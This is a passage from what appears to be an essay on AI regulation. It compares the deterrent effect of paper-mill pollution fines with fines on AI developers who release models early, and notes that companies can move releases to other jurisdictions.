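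The biggest difference is how much a company can gain from one violation. Fines averaging $48,000 changed the behavior of paper mills, presumably because a month of excess pollution saved them little. In the earlier example, releasing a model two months early brought Anthropic $1.35 billion in extra revenue, about 28,000 times the average mill fine. The mill study provides no evidence that a modest fine would deter such a release.

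Strict enforcement can also lead companies to move their business. Shimshack and Ward cite research showing that paper companies produced less in states with stricter environmental rules. AI developers can similarly release a model elsewhere first, as they have sometimes done before launching in the EU. If violations fell after a fine, a regulator would therefore need to check whether developers had become more careful or had just released fewer models in its territory.
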